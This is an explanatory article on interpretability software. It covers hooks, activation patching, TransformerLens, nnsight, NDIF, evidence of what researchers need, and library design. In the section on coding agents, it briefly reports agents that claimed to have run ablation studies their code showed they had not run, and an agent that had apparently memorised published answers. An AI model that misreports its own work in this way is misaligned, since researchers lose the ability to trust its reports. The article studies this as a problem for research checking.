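# Shared software libraries and remote-access services for interpretability research: building them and keeping them running

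## What interpretability libraries and remote-access services do

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers try to find which internal parts of a model hold a given piece of information, and which parts the model depends on to produce an answer. They need special software because the programs people usually use to run models return the output and throw away nearly everything the model computed along the way.

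An interpretability library is an installable package that gives researchers a uniform way to read and change a model's internal values. A remote-access service is a hosted system that keeps large models loaded and runs researchers' experiments on them. Outside the companies that train models, both depend on open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download.

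### Layers, activations and hooks

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for teaching and testing.

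These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information into each vector from earlier positions in the text, but never from later ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

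An activation is any value that the model computes along this path, such as the output of layer 5 at the third token. Activations change with the input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed across prompts. An intervention is a change made to an activation during a run to see how the output changes.

The basic tool for both reading and intervening is the hook. PyTorch, the programming framework behind most open-weight models, builds a model out of nested parts, and a researcher can attach a function to any of them. PyTorch calls that function each time the part runs and passes it the current values. If the function returns new values, the rest of the model computes with those instead; if it returns nothing, the run continues unchanged. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a hook sets just three neurons in one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B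 to 10. On the prompt "The truth is the", the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

### Activation patching, with one name changed

Setting neurons to an arbitrary value shows that they matter, but it is a poor way to learn what they do. An activation encodes many facts about a prompt at once (the language, the topic, who did what), and overwriting it with a constant disturbs all of them. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another run, on a prompt chosen to differ in a single respect.

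Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a pair that has become a standard teaching case. Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The natural next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 Small knows it. Now change one name, so that the sentence ends "Mary gave the bag to", and the natural next word becomes "John". Call these the John prompt and the Mary prompt, after the person who gives the bag away. The experiment takes three runs:

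1. Run the John prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Mary prompt untouched and record how strongly the model prefers one name to the other.
3. Run the Mary prompt again, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the activation with the saved one from the John prompt. Record the preference again.

Nanda measures the preference as a logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which equals the logarithm of the odds between the two names. On sentences of this type, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 in favour of the right name, making it about 33 (e^3.5) times as likely as the wrong one. Suppose the unpatched Mary prompt gives −3.5 and the patch changes this to 0. The two names are then equally likely, and copying a single activation has undone half of the difference between the prompts. If the value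 stays at −3.5, copying that activation was not enough to change the answer.

Each patch tests only one place in the model, so researchers repeat the test across layers and tokens. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and the prompt has 14 tokens, which gives 168 places to try. The first nine tokens are the same in both prompts, and each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so patching those nine changes nothing. That leaves 60 patched runs for one pair of sentences at the coarsest level of detail. Testing individual attention heads or neurons, or more pairs of sentences, takes more runs. Writing the hooks by hand is possible, but tedious and easy to get wrong.

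Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A component that detects only that a name should come next would respond the same way to both prompts, so patching would miss it.

They also warn that the direction of copying matters. To explain the answer "Mary", a researcher can copy activations out of the John prompt's run to test whether they are enough to bring that answer back, or copy activations into it to test whether the model can do without the originals. If the answer depends on two components that must both be right, restoring only one won't bring the answer back, but breaking either one will spoil it. A researcher who ran only the restoring experiment would therefore miss both components. So a useful tool has to let the researcher choose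 the place, direction and measurement, rather than offer only a fixed menu of ready-made analyses.

### Where the experiment runs

An ordinary chat or completion interface accepts text and returns text. A user could type in both prompts above and compare the replies. If the interface also reported token probabilities, the user could compute the logit difference for the two untouched runs. The user could not reproduce the third run, because the interface provides no way to refer to a layer or put a value there. *The Fabric*, a page from the publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University, calls this black-box access and names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples.

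Outside researchers are limited more by permission than by technology. A company that holds a model's parameters can run any intervention on it, but the leading companies keep their parameters secret and sell only the outputs. Researchers elsewhere therefore work on open-weight models and have to decide whose computers to run them on.

With a library, the model runs on the researcher's own hardware, such as a laptop, a rented notebook or a university's graphics processors (GPUs). That is enough for GPT-2 Small. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, laboratories with high-end GPUs can manage models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They also cite a model of 530 billion parameters that fills a terabyte of GPU memory. Someone has to split a model that large across several machines before the first experiment can start, and the experiment's code has to work with the separate pieces.

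A remote-access service runs experiments on the machines that already host the model. The researcher writes an intervention locally and sends it to the service, which applies it during the model's run and returns only the values the researcher requested. This selectivity is necessary in practice with large models, because their activations add up to enormous amounts of data. A researcher who wants the ten passages, out of millions, that most activate a given neuron would wait far longer if the service sent back every activation instead of just those passages.

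A library and a remote-access service can share an interface. nnsight, the library that NDIF's team develops, runs an experiment on a local model by default and sends the same code to NDIF when the user adds `remote=True`. Anyone may install nnsight and use it on their own machines. NDIF's GPUs are scarcer, and it reserves them for educational and research users with a U.S. affiliation or a U.S. collaborator.

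### From hand-written hooks to public tools

For years, researchers mostly wrote their own PyTorch hooks for each experiment. This worked while the models fit on one machine. Anthropic ran into this limit early because its interpretability team wanted to study the company's largest models, so it built an internal system called Garcon (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *Garcon*, December 2021). A researcher started a server that held the model, connected to it from a notebook, and sent it functions to run at named points inside the network.

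Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing infrastructure. The team came to use it for nearly all its interpretability work, even on models small enough not to need it, partly because a server with the model already loaded shortened the wait for a first result. Anthropic published the design, but Elhage and colleagues described the code as closely tied to the company's systems, so outsiders had to build their own version.

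Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Garcon paper, left Anthropic to do independent research and found the open tools so frustrating that he wrote TransformerLens. It dates from 2022 and takes much of its interface from Garcon. He meant it for small models and for people without the backing of an industrial laboratory. TransformerLens is only a library, with no remote-access service, so it did not solve the problem of working with very large models.

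nnsight and NDIF took up that problem. The U.S. National Science Foundation, or NSF, gave Northeastern $9 million to build a platform on which U.S. researchers could examine the internals of large language models, a capability that it described as unavailable in academia at the time. Northeastern University (2024) announced the grant on 2 May, and the paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which describes both the library and the service, followed later that year.

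All three public tools are still active in late 2026. TransformerLens released version 3.0 in April, and Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls it the project's biggest release. It supports 48 model architectures, up from roughly two dozen in version 2.0, and about 9,000 individual models. Jonah Larson had become lead maintainer, responsible for fixing, reviewing and releasing the software, in February, when his predecessor, Bryce Meyer, needed to step back. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight, which works with any PyTorch model, was released on 23 November, according to NDIF's *nnsight* page on the Python package index.

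NDIF is open and free to use. It runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models ranging from the six-billion-parameter class to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Other software has begun to depend on it. PatchLens, the beginners' tool, lets people perform activation patching in a browser by dragging one cell onto another, and each drag runs an experiment on NDIF's machines. Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens in a study with 61 non-experts. Three of its five authors also appear on NDIF's team page, so it is not quite an outside user, but it does show that a service can serve people who will never write a hook.

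### Finishing a release, sustaining a tool

A maintained library or running service needs work for as long as people use it, even after the team has finished a release.

Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, for example, took more than a year of design and programming, and Larson announced it along with plans for the next year: bug fixes within a month, then more architectures and a way to spread a model over several devices, which the new system still lacked, and later the possible removal of the old loading system. Much of this work arises because people outside the project keep publishing new kinds of models that researchers want to study. Under the old design, each new architecture had to be reimplemented inside the library and checked against the original. The project gave this burden as the reason for the redesign in its funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects.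 The new design reduces the work of adding each architecture but doesn't eliminate it.

Experiments that depend on a remote-access service stop the day its operators or GPUs are gone, whereas an installed library keeps working for a while with the models it already supports, even if its developers stop maintaining it. NDIF's award is a four-year cooperative agreement that began in May 2024, according to HigherGov, a database of U.S. government contracts and grants, so the service will need a renewal or other funding in 2028.

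A time-limited team, meaning an engineering group with fixed funding, a defined goal and an end date, is well suited to the concentrated effort of building a new library or a first working service. One example is a focused research organization, which brings together scientists and engineers for a few years to build one tool or dataset. Ongoing maintenance is awkward for such a team, because after it disbands, users will still report bugs and request support for models that did not exist when it planned its work.

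## Finding out what researchers lack before building anything

A team with a fixed end date can usually choose its project only once, so it should check that researchers need the tool before writing any code. Researchers need a new tool when they want to run an experiment, can't run it with the tools they have, and would run it if they had the new one. Most of the evidence people offer for a new tool covers only some of these conditions. For example, a gap between the models researchers study and the models that exist doesn't show that researchers want to close it, or that missing software prevents them from doing so.

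### A survey of 184 papers

The best-documented evidence of what researchers need comes from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built nnsight and NDIF. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. They then removed works published before 2019, surveys, tutorials, and papers with no experiments on open-weight models that use the transformer architecture, as nearly all language models do. That left 184 papers.

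For each paper, the team took the largest model by parameter count and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The scores came from two public leaderboards. For models on neither leaderboard, mostly older BERT-type ones, the team estimated scores from models of similar size.

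Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored 40% or lower, although more capable open-weight models were available by then. In 2019–2020 the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that a shortage of capable models could not fully explain why researchers studied smaller, less capable ones, and that engineering and infrastructure barriers may be part of the reason.

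The word "may" is needed because research takes months, so many of the papers from early 2023 probably began before the better models came out. Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, was released in July 2024, too late for most of the surveyed papers. The sample also comes from one review's bibliography, which may favour well-known studies of older models. However, the method overstates the size of the models people mostly use, because a paper with nearly all its work on GPT-2 and a single check on a 70-billion-parameter model counts as a 70-billion paper.

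The survey is now two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the count.

### Why researchers still choose small models

Some researchers use small models because their hardware can't run larger ones. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) analyses seven models of up to 27 billion parameters. Each is the largest in its family's latest release that would run on a single A100, the biggest GPU the researchers had. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on one 48-gigabyte GPU, but gives no reason for not using larger ones. Some recent work does use larger models, such as *Activation Oracles* (2025), which includes Llama 3.3 70B alongside models of 8 and 9 billion parameters.

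Sometimes researchers need a more efficient method rather than another library. A trained lens, for example, uses a small translator to turn an activation into the tokens that are most likely at that point in the model's computation. According to Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, earlier researchers had applied trained lenses only to models of up to 20 billion parameters, because the translators grow with the square of the model's width and training them takes a great deal of memory. Pettyjohn and colleagues redesigned the mathematics of the translators, which cut the number of trainable parameters by up to 98.4%, and trained 482 of them for Llama 3.3 70B.

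Researchers also have good scientific reasons to use small models. A new method is easiest to check on a model that others have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's explanations with those from six published analyses. Five concerned versions of GPT-2 or the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and the sixth concerned a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Other questions require many separately trained copies of a model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared models trained from different random starting points to see when a certain attention pattern develops. Few groups could afford to train such a set at 70 billion parameters.

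Findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones, and Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when they do. But architecture may matter more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares circuits, the groups of internal parts that carry out a task, in six models. The design of the attention layers predicted a circuit's shape better than the parameter count did. In models whose attention heads share part of their computation to save memory, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, while in models of similar size without this sharing they were spread out. A researcher worried about generality might therefore gain more from a library that covers many architectures than from a service that hosts one very large model.

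The closest thing to an experiment on what researchers would do with better access is a German pilot for a European service. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) ran NDIF's software on eight GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences. The organisers chose 16 of 29 applicants, partly for their explicit need for heavy computation, and gave them free access to models of up to 70 billion parameters for six weeks in May and June 2025. The users mostly ran GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, and used the 70-billion one only occasionally. They mainly asked for modern compact models to be added, although some also asked for larger ones.

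The large model took up five of the eight GPUs, and models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed, which may have discouraged people from using it. Six weeks is also a short time to move from a first test on GPT-2 to a serious study of a bigger model. Still, if these researchers had mainly lacked access to large models, they would probably have used the one on offer more.

A team considering a new tool could get better evidence with little effort. It could repeat the count on the past year's papers, then ask their authors which model they would have preferred and what stopped them from using it. If the model didn't fit on their GPUs, that would favor a remote-access service, and if their library didn't support it, that would favor work on a library. If they didn't need a bigger model, the team would have a reason to build something else.

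### Six libraries and the gaps they fill

The next step is to check whether a suitable tool already exists. TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene (a library for describing interventions) were in use by 2024. Three newer ones are *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) and *Murano* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026).

| Library | What its developers set out to provide | Builds on |
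|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | One set of names and hooks for GPT-style language models | PyTorch |
| pyvene | Interventions that a researcher sets up as a configuration | PyTorch, optionally nnsight |
| nnsight | Access to the internals of any PyTorch model, on local or remote machines | PyTorch |
| nnterp | The same names for the same parts in every model family, with automatic tests | nnsight |
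| Interpreto | Scores for how much each input word mattered, plus tools to find and label concepts in activations | nnsight |
| Murano | A whole study, from loading a model to evaluating the result, as one pipeline | nnterp and nnsight |

Three of the six build on nnsight, so they are more like layers than competing tools. Their developers don't have to solve model access again, but a fault in nnsight can affect all three.

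Adding a capability is a higher bar for a new library than adding convenience. A simple test is to ask its developers for an experiment that no existing tool can run. nnsight passes when used with NDIF, because it lets people experiment on models they could not otherwise load. On models that fit locally, it differs much less from other tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed nnsight, TransformerLens, pyvene and an older toolkit called baukit on the same machine. With Llama 3.1 8B, one batch of activation patching took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds in all four. TransformerLens, tested before its 2026 redesign, took about 21 seconds to load the model, while the others took 6 or less. The researchers advised choosing by usability, features and fit with existing code.

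The newer libraries mostly offer convenience. Bayat Makou and colleagues list seven kinds of operation, such as recording activations, patching and steering, and report that Murano is the only library in their comparison whose documented interface covers all seven. Poché and colleagues make a similar comparison, which also favours their own library. Developers choose which features to compare, and a researcher who needs only two of the seven operations gains little from the other five.

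Convenience can still be worth funding if it saves time or prevents mistakes, but someone has to measure whether it does. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the core code for one published intervention and counted 10 statements in Murano against 14 in nnsight. They note that such counts don't measure usability, and that they didn't test how long users take or how many errors they make. A funder would learn more from a small study that gave two groups of researchers the same task with different libraries than from any feature table.

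### What usage figures measure

Usage figures are the other common evidence of need. During TransformerLens's 2025 funding appeal, a supporter commented on Manifund that over 500 public GitHub repositories depended on the package, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. This is evidence that many people have written code with it and that an abrupt shutdown would cause trouble. But a student's abandoned exercise counts as much as a research group's daily tool, and one person can own several repositories. Private code isn't counted at all, so the figure may overstate or understate active use.

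Authors may cite a tool because they used it, or only to explain why they built something else, as Dumas does with TransformerLens. Starring a tool on GitHub takes one click, and people seldom undo it, so the star count measures accumulated attention and hardly ever falls, even when users leave the tool.

A count of institutions shows how widely a tool has spread, but a single doctoral student can add a university to the list. A count of requests to a service can come mostly from a few heavy users. The German pilot peaked at more than 700 requests in a day, from at most 16 people. The GPT-2 example in the previous section took 60 patched runs for one pair of sentences, so if each run were a separate request, twelve such sweeps would produce 720.

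The results of user surveys depend on who answers. Heithoff and colleagues report that about half of the pilot's users estimated time savings of 10–30%, another 33% estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Those shares would fit a total of only six respondents, and the report notes that few users gave feedback. Endorsements are also subject to bias. Nanda, who created TransformerLens, recommended funding it and paid for two months of the work himself. He disclosed that several of his projects would benefit.

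More informative measures take more effort to collect. A team could read the methods sections of a sample of recent papers and record which tool produced the results, or check how many of last year's users are still active. A team that runs a service could also look at what users did during an outage. The service was a convenience if most of them switched to a smaller local model and carried on, but they needed it if they stopped work.

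### Whether coding agents make libraries unnecessary

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and correct their own mistakes, have weakened the case for new libraries. A hook takes only a few lines of PyTorch, and if an agent can write one for any model on request, a researcher has less reason to learn a library's conventions or wait for its maintainer to support a new architecture. The interpretability company Goodfire used agents in its own research for several months. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the company says the most important tool it found for making them effective was a connection that lets an agent run code in a notebook, which is useful in any field.

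Other groups have given their agents an interpretability library. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and gave it tools written in TransformerLens to study components of known circuits. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, and its explanations were competitive with those of human experts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes agents that write and run their own Python, but on a model already loaded in TransformerLens. The developers of mlxterp, another library, went further and designed it for both people and agents. Its *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes experiments that an agent can run overnight.

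These projects show how researchers equip agents, but not that agents need the equipment, because none of them compared an agent using a library with the same agent using only PyTorch. Today's agents are also much stronger than Opus 4.1, so an argument for libraries that relied on agents being poor programmers would not last long. The better arguments would hold even if agents wrote flawless code.

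Researchers need results they can compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Even a small choice in activation patching, such as measuring the effect in probabilities instead of logits, can change which components look most important. If every researcher's agent writes its own implementation, such choices multiply and become harder to spot. A library cannot make two teams pick the same method, but it can give them the same defaults and make departures visible.

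Shared code also helps people find errors. Most researchers load models through Hugging Face's Transformers library. Dumas reports that from version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a list-like container. Code that took the first item of the output had previously got the activations for every prompt in a batch. After the change, it got only those for the first prompt and could keep running without an error message, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Whenever nnterp loads a model, it checks the shapes of the model's outputs, and its tests caught the problem on the first day. An agent could write the same check, but only if someone thought to ask for it, and the fix would protect one project instead of every user.

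Developers also use established libraries as a trusted reference for testing new ones. *TDHook* (2025), which introduces another interpretability library, describes tests that compare the library's results with those of nnsight and two other packages.

Checking matters more as agents do more of the research. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that remove a component to see what breaks) when their code showed they hadn't. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) compares an automated reviewer that can run a project's code with one that can only read it, and argues that some failures appear only when the code runs.

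Haklay and colleagues found signs that their agent had memorised the published answer to at least one of its tasks. An agent that has memorised the answer could report the right conclusion even if its experiment was broken, so agreement with the literature would be weak evidence that its hooks worked.

In the same project, agents and shared tools also caught human mistakes. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

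Coding agents reduce the value of a library whose main benefit is shorter code. Tests, reference results and agreed defaults keep their value, so a team building a library now should put more of its effort into them. Agents also don't remove hardware limits, because programming skill can't fit a 405-billion-parameter model onto a single GPU.

### Closed models

Researchers most lack access to the internals of closed models, which include the most capable ones, and no open tool can provide it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name this lack of access as a key limitation of nnsight and NDIF. *Activation Oracles* includes one closed model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but only Anthropic can supply its activations.

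The main proposal for closing this gap is structured access, in which the company keeps the parameters and outside researchers get an interface that shows far more than the final text. Bucknall and Trager proposed such interfaces in 2023, after analysing the methods that AI researchers use. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues surveyed the kinds of safety research that text-only access hinders. They were concerned with auditing, because an outside inspector who can see only a model's answers cannot use many of the methods that might reveal a hidden fault.

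NDIF's designers had this use in mind from the start. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) presents the system as a middle way between secrecy and open release, which no developer can reverse once people have copied the model. A neutral organisation could host a closed model, so that neither its owner nor the researchers would have to trust a competitor with their secrets. To prevent theft, the host would limit outgoing data so that copying the parameters would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months.

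By a rough calculation, that limit would have to be tight. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. For a theft of the model to take six months, the service would have to send no more than about 50 kilobytes a second to all its users combined. A single activation vector from that model is about 33 kilobytes. Researchers could work within this limit if they ran their calculations on the host's machines and downloaded only summary numbers, such as a logit difference, but they could not download large sets of activations to study later. Some users of the German pilot did this, even though a download could take half an hour.

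NDIF protects its shared models from damage by letting users work on a copy of the parameters, but a company with a secret model would also have to stop users from reading that copy. Engineers can probably solve such problems, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to support their system. The main obstacle is getting a company's permission, so a time-limited team whose goal is access to closed models should have a signed agreement with a company before it hires anyone.

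## Designing a library: three ways to reach a model's internals

Hugging Face's Transformers library has separate code for each model family. Dumas points out that GPT-2's layers are named `transformer.h`, while Llama's are named `model.layers`. An interpretability library can replace this code with its own, keep the code and translate the names, or let users use the model's existing names.

TransformerLens originally replaced Hugging Face's model code with its own, in a class called HookedTransformer. Since version 3.0, it has kept Hugging Face's code and translated the names of the model's components, using a class called TransformerBridge. nnsight keeps the original names and is designed mainly to run the user's code at the right point in the model's computation.

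The patching experiment with John and Mary shows how the three differ in use. Each time, the researcher runs GPT-2 Small on the John prompt, takes the output of layer 5 at the token where the prompts differ, and copies that activation into the run on the Mary prompt. Both libraries count layers from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth of 12.

### HookedTransformer: a rebuilt model

TransformerLens's developers wrote a single transformer, HookedTransformer, with settings for the ways real models vary. TransformerLens's *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the source code, includes four settings just for how a model represents word order. When a user asks for GPT-2, the library downloads the parameters from Hugging Face, rearranges them into its own layout and runs the model in its own code.

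Because the developers control that code, they can put an access point wherever they like. They call it a HookPoint. It returns its input unchanged and exists only so that a researcher can attach a hook to it. The patching experiment looks like this:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
place = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"

_, john = model.run_with_cache(john_prompt)

def patch(activation, hook):
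    activation[:, -5] = john[place][:, -5]
    return activation

logits = model.run_with_hooks(mary_prompt, fwd_hooks=[(place, patch)])
```

The call to `run_with_cache` runs the John prompt and saves its activations under standard names. The function `patch` receives the matching activation from the Mary run, overwrites it at one token and returns it. Position −5 is the fifth token from the end, the name that differs.

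Counting from the end avoids a common mistake. By default, TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-text token to every prompt, even for models that were trained without one. It does this because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. The extra token moves the name from position 9 to position 10. According to TransformerLens, off-by-one errors in position usually come from this setting.

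Controlling the code also lets a researcher start a run partway through the model. In a sweep of 60 patched runs, the layers before each patch compute the same values every time, so HookedTransformer can skip them and begin at the layer that receives the patched activation.

The drawback is that the researcher studies a copy. Larson calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs". A slightly wrong scaling factor, for example, could change the model's activations even though its text stays fluent. Developers also have to extend the copy for each new architecture.

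### TransformerBridge: the original model behind an adapter

TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's own model and adds a layer of common names. For each model family, a developer writes an adapter, a short description that maps those names to the family's parts. GPT-2's adapter, for instance, maps `blocks` to `transformer.h` and `embed` to `transformer.wte`. The bridge then attaches hook points to the parts the adapter lists.

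For the patching experiment, only the first two lines change:

```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
place = "blocks.5.hook_out"
```

The old name for the location still works as an alias. TransformerLens's migration guide lists the functions that carry over unchanged, including the two used in this experiment.

Some adapters have to split up a model's components as well as rename them. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares queries with keys across positions to determine which tokens to draw information from, and the values carry that information. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* includes an adapter for Baichuan, a model family that computes all three vectors with one combined matrix. To let a researcher change only the queries, an adapter has to separate them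 from the keys and values.

Common names can also hide differences between model families. TransformerLens' reference page for the bridge, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, gives an example. Most models rescale a vector just before each attention layer or multilayer perceptron, and the hooks for those inputs normally read the vector before this rescaling. OLMo 2 and BERT-style models rescale afterwards, so the same hook names read a vector from a different point in the computation. Researchers comparing families need to know this because the code will run on both kinds of model without an error.

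The bridge can't start a run at a middle layer, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers. TransformerLens's developers rejected two workarounds. Changes to Hugging Face's internals would break easily when that library was updated, and skipping layers by raising errors would corrupt the model's state.

In return, the bridge can use Hugging Face's own code. For instance, it can now spread a model over several GPUs by passing the request to Hugging Face's loader. It also accepts a model that the user has already loaded, such as one compressed to lower precision to save memory.

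### nnsight: code that waits for the model

With both TransformerLens designs, the researcher puts each change in a function and names the place where it should run. nnsight lets the researcher write as if the activations were already there:

```python
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(john_prompt):
    john = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()

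with model.trace(mary_prompt):
    model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -5] = john[:, -5]
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Normally, Python would run the indented lines as soon as it reached them, before the model had computed anything. NDIF's documentation for version 0.6.2 explains how nnsight avoids this:

1. nnsight captures the indented code as a syntax tree, which is Python's structured form of a program, and leaves the block without running it.
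2. It runs the captured code in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program.
3. When the code asks for a layer's output, the thread pauses.
4. When the model reaches that layer, a PyTorch hook passes the real value to the thread. The code then continues to its next request, and the model computes with any changes the code has made.

NDIF's November 2026 notes for version 0.8.4 describe the same interleaving of the user's code with the model's run but don't go into threads. Calling `.save()` keeps a value after the block ends, and nnsight discards everything else.

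The version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described in 2024 recorded the user's operations as a graph and ran them only after the block ended. The graph helped with sending experiments to a remote service. The thread-based version instead gives the code real values as the model produces them, so a researcher can print an activation or use an ordinary `if` statement on it.

#### Why the order of reading matters

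Suppose a researcher's code requests layer 5's output and then layer 2's. The thread pauses until the model reaches layer 5. By then the model has passed layer 2, and nnsight didn't keep that output because no code had requested it yet. The model won't compute layer 2 again during this run, so nnsight stops with an `OutOfOrderError` and reports that the code missed the value.

The fix is to read the values in the order the model computes them, store them in variables and then combine them in any order. The rule also applies inside a layer, where attention comes before the multilayer perceptron and both come before the layer's final output. TransformerLens doesn't have this restriction, because the user attaches all the functions before the run starts.

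The same waiting causes a less obvious problem when a model generates several tokens. If the user loops over the generation steps without setting a limit, the thread waits for another step after the last one, and code after the loop never runs. NDIF recommends specifying the number of steps.

Running in order also lets a researcher who needs only early layers end the run as soon as the code has them. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* says this often makes such experiments two to five times as fast on large models.

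#### Living with the model's own names

nnsight needs no adapter, so it works with any PyTorch network, including one that a researcher wrote that morning. The user, however, has to cope with each family's names and with any changes Hugging Face makes.

GPT-2's layers now return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, the same change that caused silent bugs with Llama and Qwen. If the patching experiment above were written in the old style, with `output[0]` in both places, `output[0]` would select the first prompt. The index −5 would then pick one of the 768 numbers in each token's vector instead of one token's whole vector. The shapes would still match, so the code would run without an error but copy a single number at each of the 14 tokens.

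nnterp protects users from this, because its `layers_output[5]` always refers to the activations themselves, whether or not the model wraps them in a tuple. With its common names over Hugging Face's own code, nnterp ends up close to TransformerBridge, but its users can still write nnsight code wherever the common names don't reach.

### Reaching values inside a layer

PyTorch hooks give access only to the inputs and outputs of a part of the model, which excludes some of the most studied values. For example, the attention pattern, the table of weights that shows how much each token attends to each earlier one, is usually a temporary variable inside an attention layer, and fast implementations of attention don't build the full table.

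HookedTransformer has a HookPoint at this spot. TransformerBridge makes Hugging Face's model use "eager" attention, a slower implementation that does build the table. nnsight can rewrite a layer's code as it runs, so that the user can reach every operation inside the layer by a name taken from Hugging Face's source.

nnterp uses this nnsight feature to offer attention patterns under a common name, and it also needs eager attention. Dumas warns that a new Hugging Face release could break the feature just by renaming a variable, and nnterp doesn't offer it for every model. Keeping the original code is therefore less of a guarantee than it sounds. The deeper a researcher wants to look, the more the library depends on details that Hugging Face never promised to keep.

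### Folding normalisation into the weights

HookedTransformer moved a model's parameters into a new layout and, by default, also rewrote them into a form that is easier to interpret. This rewriting explains many of the mismatches that people find when they compare its activations with those from another library.

GPT-2 applies a step called LayerNorm before each attention layer and each multilayer perceptron. LayerNorm takes a vector x, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result z. It then multiplies each entry of z by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift b. The next step is usually linear: it multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a bias c. Writing ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the two steps together give

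W(g ⊙ z + b) + c.

Multiplying entry by entry by g is the same as multiplying by diag(g), the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Expanding the brackets gives

W(g ⊙ z + b) + c = (W diag(g))z + (Wb + c).

The right-hand side is a single linear step with weights W′ = W diag(g) and bias c′ = Wb + c. The library can compute both once, when it loads the model, and then drop g and b.

For example, let z = (1, −1), g = (3, 0.5), b = (1, 4), W = (2, −1) and c = 0.5. In the original form, scaling and shifting z gives (4, 3.5), and the linear step gives 2 × 4 − 3.5 + 0.5 = 5. In the folded form, W′ = (6, −0.5) and c′ = 2 − 4 + 0.5 = −1.5, which give the same result, 6 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 5.

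Folding helps because W alone can mislead. In the example, the layer looks twice as sensitive to the first number as to the second judging by W alone, but W′ shows that it is 12 times as sensitive. *further comments*, a technical note on TransformerLens, argues that it never makes sense to treat the scale and the weights as separate objects.

The division by the standard deviation remains, because it depends on the whole input and no fixed matrix can reproduce it. Researchers often treat the standard deviation as a constant for a given token.

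#### Removing what the model ignores

Three further changes remove quantities that have no effect on the model's predictions.

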